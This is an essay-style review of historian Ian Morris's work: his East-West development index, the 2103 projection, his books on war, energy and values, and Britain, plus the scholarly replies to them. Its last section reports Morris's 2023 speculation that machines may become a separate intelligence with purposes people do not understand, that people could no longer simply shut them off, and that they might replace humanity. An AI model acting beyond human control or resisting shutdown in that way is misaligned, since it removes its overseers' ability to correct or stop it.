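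Pomeranz also objected to using East and West as units. Most of the world has belonged to neither for most of history, and it is unclear whether Vietnam became Western when France colonised it. Morris's answer was to compare only the cores, and he cited Pomeranz's own warning that comparing the wrong parts of Europe and China gives misleading results. Comparing cores works for deciding which of two leading regions was ahead, but it leaves India and Africa without published scores. Morris nonetheless ranks both below East Asia.

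### Ideas, religion and the uniqueness of Europe

Morris thought ideas had little independent influence. He wrote that each age gets the thought it needs. His main example is the Axial Age, the centuries around 500 BC, when Greek philosophy, Confucianism, Buddhism and related traditions arose across Eurasia. In a lecture to Stanford freshmen that Parry attended, Morris traced these traditions to a change in government. Between 1000 and 500 BC, the population from the Mediterranean to China at least doubled. Kings who had claimed a direct connection to the gods gave way to rulers more like chief executives, with bureaucracies, taxes and paid armies. People who could no longer reach the divine through their king tried to reach it themselves, by living ethically or renouncing desire. Rulers eventually adopted these ideas for their own purposes.

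On this account, Socrates was part of something that happened in several places, and Morris had come to agree with the anthropologists who laughed. Pomeranz, who rejected much else in the book, found this part reasonable. Historians often attribute large consequences to small differences between ancient thinkers whose work survives only in fragments.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama told Parry that Morris takes ideas too lightly. His example was Max Weber's argument that the Protestant Reformation encouraged individualism and literacy and so helped shape capitalism. Fukuyama did not deny that material conditions matter, but he thought they could not explain the rise of the modern world on their own. The Axial Age does not settle the disagreement, because the appearance of similar ideas in several places at once suggests a shared cause but is little evidence of what the ideas did afterwards.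 The Reformation is a harder case for Morris because it divided countries that all faced the Atlantic.

Duchesne's attack was much more hostile. He had just published *The Uniqueness of Western Civilization* (2011), which traces Western creativity to the competitive spirit of Indo-European aristocrats, and his review in *Reviews in History* is as much a polemic against multiculturalism as a discussion of Morris. He wrongly claimed that Morris did not treat the Roman Empire as a core region, although Morris's list of cores includes the central Mediterranean from 100 BC to AD 200. He also accused Morris of drawing on Gavin Menzies's discredited theory that Chinese fleets reached America in 1421. Morris replied in the same journal that month, pointing out that in his own book he had compared Menzies to Erich von Däniken, who believed that aliens had visited the ancient world, and stated outright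 that the fleets never reached America.

Duchesne's better argument concerns evidential research, a Chinese scholarly movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Morris had written that it matched Europe's scientific revolution in every way except that it produced no mechanical model of nature. Duchesne thought this exception was the essential difference. The Chinese scholars were mostly establishing the correct texts of ancient classics. In his reply, Morris agreed that they had not begun to move towards modern science, and said he had aimed to explain why. His agreement makes his original comparison look too generous.

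Duchesne also cited the growth of English publishing, from about 6,000 titles in the 1620s to about 56,000 in the 1790s. Morris's index can hardly reflect this growth, because neither region scores a full point for information technology before the nineteenth century. His scores therefore provide no evidence for or against the view that print and argument made Europe different.

Morris argued that lists of great Europeans prove nothing, because anybody could draw up similar lists for Persia, India or China. An explanation of Western dominance has to compare regions by an explicit standard. He is right about the lists, but his standard measures material results, so it cannot show whether culture helped produce them.

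### The year 2103

In 2000 the West scored about 906 points and the East about 565. If both kept growing as they had in the twentieth century, the East would catch up in 2103, when each would score just over 5,000.

The date is far more precise than the method allows. The figures imply growth of about 1.7 per cent a year in the West and 2.1 per cent in the East, and the date depends on the small difference between those rates. The East would catch up around 2190 if it grew a tenth more slowly than that, and around 2070 if it grew a tenth faster.

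The level is just as uncertain. If the traits shared 5,000 points equally, each would score 1,250, five times the highest score for any trait in the year 2000. The largest city would have about 133 million people, and everyone in the core would use over a million kilocalories a day. The 5,000 figure comes from projecting the total score. Projecting each trait separately at its own twentieth-century rate gives the West more than 33,000 points in 2100, nearly all of them for weapons and information technology. Both calculations assume that the last century's growth continues, but their results differ more than sixfold.

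Morris argued that growth on this scale would change what human beings are. He drew on the futurist Ray Kurzweil for one version of this change. Kurzweil predicts a singularity, a merger of human and machine intelligence after which life would be unrecognisable. Parry reports that Morris thought something like it might create new ways of thinking, fighting, working and ageing. The distinction between East and West would then stop mattering, as would the date when the East overtook the West.

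The alternative was collapse. Morris held that development produces the forces that undermine it, as growing populations exhaust their resources, trade spreads disease, and neighbours learn the core's techniques and turn them against it. Rome in the first century AD and Song China in the eleventh each reached a little over 40 points and then declined. He called this level a hard ceiling, which nobody broke until the British learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. The danger today is how people might respond to the famines and migrations that climate change causes. Morris told Parry that "the entire world has become one big experiment", whereas Rome's fall was regional and happened without nuclear weapons.

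Pomeranz found the ceiling plausible but unproven. Without fossil fuels no society could have scored much higher, since energy makes up most of the score. But a society that reaches the limit might stay there for a long time until bad luck or bad government brings it down, and two cases are too few to tell whether collapse must soon follow. The fall of Rome also looks milder in Morris's own figures than in his warning. Western energy capture dropped by about a fifth between AD 100 and 700, though it didn't fully recover until about 1700.

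If growth continued at its twentieth-century rate, it would soon produce a very strange world, but a trend line can't show that growth will continue at that rate until something breaks. Growth might slow instead. Pomeranz expected a very unequal world somewhere between the singularity and collapse. He saw no sign that villagers a hundred miles outside Mogadishu would share in a merger of minds and machines, and he thought New York could afford better protection from rising seas than Dhaka could.

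## Later books and public roles: war, values, Britain and the future

*Why the West Rules* ended with nuclear war as one way the growth of civilisation might stop. In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), Morris argued that war had also made much of that growth possible. He started from a contrast that had surprised him: violence killed 10 to 20 per cent of people in Stone Age societies but only 1 to 2 per cent in the twentieth century, despite two world wars, the Holocaust and nuclear weapons. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had tried to explain the same decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), but Morris told Parry that Pinker had not used enough history. Morris argued that war itself had reduced the violence.

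### War and the size of states

When one group of chimpanzees defeats another, it kills the losers or drives them off. Human victors can also absorb them, so societies that win wars tend to grow. The ruler of a large society wants his subjects to farm and pay taxes, so he has a selfish reason to stop them killing each other. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in the seventeenth century. Wiblin and Harris (2022) quote Morris's summary, that governments "scare their people straight", in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

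Morris called wars that had this effect productive, and wars that broke up large societies counterproductive. The longest run of counterproductive wars lasted from about AD 200 to 1400, when mounted nomads could raid the empires of Europe and Asia faster than the empires could respond. He estimated that the risk of violent death had fallen to 2 to 5 per cent in the ancient empires and then rose to 5 to 10 per cent. *Each Age Gets the Bloodshed it Needs* (2016), LSE's announcement of a lecture he gave in London, puts the risk today at under 1 per cent.

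Morris sorted wars by their results, so productive wars produce larger and safer societies by definition. Evidence could, however, disprove his claim that societies hardly ever became large in any other way. He accepted that some groups united out of fear of war before anyone conquered them. The European Union is an awkward case for his claim because its members joined voluntarily, although American forces were protecting most of them at the time.

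### How violent was the Stone Age?

The figure of 10 to 20 per cent rests on wounds in excavated skeletons and on anthropologists' records of small societies in recent times, both of which are hard to use. An arrow in the stomach may leave no mark on bone, so some violent deaths cannot be detected from skeletons, but archaeologists are also more likely to publish a massacre than a cemetery with little sign of violence. Many of the recent societies farmed rather than foraged, and many had already been disrupted by colonists and their weapons.

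The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson (2013) reviewed the 21 archaeological sites Pinker had relied on. Some had only one violent death or none, others overlapped, and the rest came disproportionately from unusually violent places. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies and found that lone killers had committed more than half of them. This finding matters less for Morris, because he counted murders as well as deaths in war. A study by José María Gómez and colleagues (2016) in *Nature* is more damaging. They compared causes of death in about a thousand mammal species and 600 human populations, and estimated that violence caused about 2 per cent of deaths when our species began. The rate was similar in prehistoric bands and tribes, and much higher in some later periods.

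If 2 per cent is right, the twentieth century was about as dangerous as the Stone Age, and violence rose and then fell instead of declining over the long run. Morris's mechanism, the growth of stronger states, is still a plausible explanation for the fall, for which the evidence is much better. The criminologist Manuel Eisner used European records to show that homicides dropped from between 20 and 40 a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about one in the late twentieth century. Allowing for the higher medieval death rate, homicide fell from roughly 1 per cent of all deaths to 0.1 per cent, which is a large drop but from a level far below 10 per cent.

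### The nuclear exception

Morris did not recommend more conquest. By the later twentieth century nuclear weapons could kill everyone, and he told Parry that the kinds of productive war that had shaped the previous 10,000 years "no longer worked". A victor would have nothing left to govern. Peace between states now depended on what he called a globocop, a power strong enough to make war a bad bet for everybody else. Britain had been the globocop between 1815 and 1914, and the United States had been since 1945. He worried about what happens when rivals stop believing in the globocop, as he thought Germany had after 1890.

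The recent decline in violence is therefore less secure than the percentages suggest. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) argued that the largest wars are so rare, and so much larger than the others, that seventy years without one is very weak evidence that the risk has fallen. If population projections are roughly right, about nine billion people will die this century. A nuclear war that killed one billion of them would by itself return the rate of violent death to the bottom of Morris's Stone Age range.

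### Energy and values

Morris (2015) began *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* with a man he met on his first excavation in Greece, in 1982. Mr George was riding home on a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When a student asked why she was not riding, he answered that she had no donkey. Morris was among people whose idea of a proper marriage was quite unlike his own, and he wanted to know why.

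The book grew out of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, which he gave at Princeton in November 2012. In it he divided history by how people get their energy. Foragers live on wild plants and animals, farmers on domesticated ones, and modern societies on coal, oil and gas as well. He then described what people in each kind of society typically think of inequality and violence.

| Attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
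|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Differences in wealth | Bad | Good | Middling |
| Men's authority over women | Middling | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Middling | Middling to bad | Bad |

Foragers move about in small groups, so they have little to inherit and a would-be chief has little to control. Farmers need irrigation, roads, ports and stores, and top-down organisation proved the most effective way to provide them. Farmers also have land to pass on, and women in farming societies spend most of their adult lives bearing and raising children. Industrial economies do best when many people can choose their work, spend their wages and have some say in government. Pitetti (2017) explains in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that, on this argument, farmers could hold other values, but communities that did were less likely to last.

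Morris took his evidence from ethnographies of foragers, studies of peasants and modern surveys of attitudes. He told Wiblin and Harris that the correlations were very strong but that the causes were still very much open to argument. The oil monarchies of the Gulf are a useful test. Qataris use more energy per person than Americans do, yet they live under a hereditary ruler, and men have considerable legal authority over women. One can answer that selling oil does not require a large educated workforce, so Qatar never felt the pressures that changed Britain. This is reasonable, but it makes the organisation of work the cause instead of the amount of energy. Stanford News (2015) reported Morris's broader claim that societies committed to democracy, openness and gender equality have generally prospered and the others have suffered. China's growth since 1980 is hard to reconcile with the part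 about democracy.

### Four replies at Princeton

The book includes replies to the lectures from four people. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard made the most serious objection. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (Korsgaard, 2015), she distinguished the values people hold from those they ought to hold. A peasant obeys the king because he thinks kings have a right to obedience. If he came to think that his loyalty was only a means of producing more grain, it would probably weaken. Values can serve the function Morris gave them only as long as most people do not believe his explanation. Korsgaard also suggested that human beings may have some capacity to recognise real moral values, and that the power of farming elites had distorted this capacity.

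Morris called his response "My Correct Views on Everything", a title he borrowed from the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski. He denied that there were real moral values beyond those people hold. He argued that evolution had given humans a common concern for things such as fairness, love and loyalty, and that each age interpreted these to suit its source of energy.

Morris may be right that there is no further fact about whether slavery was wrong in ancient Athens, but he needs a philosophical argument for that, which the history of energy capture cannot provide. Explaining why a belief spread does not show whether it is correct. Keeping accounts also helped farming states to prosper, but that does not mean arithmetic was true only for farmers.

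The classicist Richard Seaford thought the theory was a product of its age, because it treated competition and growth as natural, as modern capitalism does. He also objected that Athenian farmers had prized equality. Morris had treated trading city-states as a special type of farming society, and could add that Athenian equality excluded women and slaves. But in his early work he had explained the ideal of equality without reference to energy.

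Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, asked what life had really been like for the people whose values Morris summarised in a few words. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what people would value if civilisation collapsed. Morris later told 80,000 Hours that he found her reply the most interesting. He recalled her saying that stories are about human beings, so they would stop being interesting if humanity turned into something else.

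### Foragers who built monuments

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow also attacked the three stages in their bestseller *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argued that early people had experimented freely with equality and hierarchy, and that farming and cities had not forced inequality on them. In *Stop making sense*, Morris (2022) accepted most of their facts but disputed their conclusions.

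One of Graeber and Wengrow's examples was the Cheyenne, who lived in small bands without chiefs for most of the year and then appointed leaders with a police force for the autumn bison hunt. Graeber and Wengrow thought this discredited the idea of evolutionary stages. Morris answered that people put somebody in charge when a big hunt required it and scattered when the food ran out, as a theory based on food would predict.

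The graves at Sungir, east of Moscow, are harder to explain. More than 30,000 years ago, hunter-gatherers there buried their dead with thousands of ivory beads and with spears of straightened mammoth tusk. If the graves were from a later period, archaeologists would take them for those of a ruling family. Morris pointed out that such burials come mostly from places where mammoth or reindeer had to pass, so a few people could control an unusually rich supply of meat. The burials stopped when the Ice Age ended and the herds dispersed, which is good evidence for his explanation. However, archaeologists risk finding an "oasis of abundance" wherever foragers turn out to have done something unexpected.

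His strongest evidence was the size of settlements. No permanent settlement had 1,000 residents before about 7000 BC, 10,000 before about 3500 BC, or 100,000 before Nineveh around 700 BC. Rome passed a million around 50 BC. Morris held that hierarchy had usually made such growth possible. Some early cities have left few signs of kings or palaces, so the link between hierarchy and city size is weaker than archaeologists thought in 1950, but it is still strong enough to support a theory about what usually survives.

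### Affluence and the Axial Age

Morris tested the connection between energy and belief more formally in a 2015 *Current Biology* paper with Nicolas Baumard, Alexandre Hyafil and Pascal Boyer. They wanted to explain the timing of the Axial Age movements, which stressed self-discipline and morality and which they dated to about 500 to 300 BC. They compared the timing with estimates of energy capture, population and political complexity in several ancient societies. Energy capture predicted the timing best, and the movements appeared once it passed roughly 20,000 kilocalories per person per day. They suggested that people who are no longer desperate care less about immediate gain and more about self-control and cooperation.

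The paper found that political complexity did not account for the timing, which counts against Morris's earlier explanation from the rise of bureaucratic states.

The energy figures were largely Morris's own, and they may not be precise enough for this purpose. He estimated that energy capture in the Western core rose by only about 10 kilocalories a year between 1000 BC and AD 100. An error of 10 per cent would therefore shift the date when a society crossed the threshold by about two centuries, as long as the period the paper was meant to explain.

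Later tests have mostly gone against the affluence theory. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2018) looked for the proposed psychological effect among 592 people in eight present-day societies and found no reliable connection between material security and belief in moralising gods. Daniel Mullins and colleagues (2018) found that many supposedly Axial ideas had appeared earlier or in other parts of the world, so there is less of a coincidence to explain. Turchin and colleagues (2022), using a much larger historical database, concluded that warfare had played a major part in the rise of moralising religions and the availability of resources a secondary one. This finding fits Morris's argument in *War!* better than it fits his paper on affluence.

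### Britain's place on the map

In *Geography Is Destiny* (2022), Morris applied his method to a single country, Britain. The book begins about 8,000 years ago, when rising seas cut Britain off from the Continent, and presents the 2016 vote to leave the European Union as the latest stage in a very old argument about what to do with Britain's geographical position.

He organised the story around three maps. On the medieval map in Hereford Cathedral, Britain lies at the edge of a world centred on Jerusalem, and for most of its history it was poorer and less important than the Continent. The second map, which the geographer Halford Mackinder drew in 1902, puts Britain in the middle, as the hub of the oceans. By then, ships and government had improved enough for Britain to use the Channel as a defence and the Atlantic as a route overseas. The third map shows the world's wealth today, with large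 concentrations in North America, western Europe and East Asia. Morris concluded that Britain had spent years arguing about the European Union when it should have been thinking about China.

The maps explain well why Britain's relations with Europe keep coming up in its politics, but they do much less to explain the vote. Leave won by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent, so the same 8,000 years would have led to the opposite result if about 640,000 people had changed sides. Scotland and London voted to remain by about three to two, although they share an island with the places that voted to leave. Harold Clarke, Matthew Goodwin and Paul Whiteley, in *Brexit: Why Britain Voted to Leave the European Union* (2017), looked instead at voters' views of immigration, the economic risks and the politicians on each side. Such views can differ between neighbours and change within months, so they are better suited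 to explaining a close result.

### Spies, soldiers and strategists

In the summer of 2011, Morris gave a seminar at CIA headquarters to about a dozen people connected with the National Intelligence Council, which prepares a report on global trends for each incoming American administration. They had invited him because of his projection for 2103. He later became a contributing editor at Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical forecasts.

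In 2015–16 he held the Philippe Roman Chair in History and International Affairs at the London School of Economics. LSE reserved this post for scholars based abroad, who each gave four public lectures and taught a seminar. In 2019 he held the Australian Army's Keogh Chair, an annual visit meant to raise the level of debate about land warfare. The Australian Army Research Centre's *2019 Keogh Chair* advertises an oration on the argument of *War!*, and The Cove's *2019 Keogh Chair* covers a second talk, on the rise and fall of the modern battle. The King Center on Global Development also lists him as having held visiting posts at the University of Zurich's business school and at a centre for the study of the mind in Santa Barbara.

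The British Academy elected Morris in 2012. According to UC Santa Barbara, he is a Corresponding Fellow, the Academy's rank for scholars who live outside Britain, and has honorary degrees from DePauw University and Birmingham, where he was an undergraduate.

Many historians distrust this kind of work. Morris said in 2023 that the most positive response he got from them was that his work made history interesting to a wider public but wasn't really serious. He thought they had some reason for this, since historians had a terrible record of predicting the future and had sometimes given powerful people very bad advice, as with the invasion of Iraq.

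### Machine intelligence and the next book

Morris made those remarks in October 2023, in a second interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which was mainly about artificial intelligence. He no longer thought humans and machines were moving towards the merger Kurzweil had predicted. He thought machines would probably become a separate kind of intelligence, with purposes that people might not understand, much as his horses understood little of what he was doing.

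He described this as an evolutionary process in which a more capable competitor replaces an older species. He thought people could no longer simply "pull the plug out of the wall", and he doubted they could plan a defence any better than the Neanderthals had against *Homo sapiens*. But he found it hard to imagine machines using violence against people, because he could think of little that both would want. Energy was the obvious candidate, but he expected a superintelligence to find new sources of it.

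Morris said that the record of past competition between species made it hard not to expect that humanity in its present form would be extinct quite soon. But he then questioned whether that record was any guide to something so new. If it is not, it also gives little support to his comparison with the Neanderthals.

Morris still considered nuclear war the greatest threat, ahead of climate change. He said the number of warheads had fallen by 90 per cent since the 1980s. The fall is closer to 80 per cent, but he was right that the remaining weapons could do as much damage in a day as the whole of the Second World War. He hoped the world could avoid a nuclear war until machines became a new kind of globocop and kept the peace for their own reasons.

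Morris did not plan to write a book about artificial intelligence. He said that the more he learned about it, the more "poorly equipped" he felt to discuss it in detail, and he thought a historian should do so only with somebody who knew the technology. The book he was working on went back to much earlier periods. He wanted to follow growth over millions of years, and had found that he needed graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes to make the early changes visible. He was having trouble with information, because he saw no good way to compare the internet with the Library of Alexandria, let alone with what an early human band knew.
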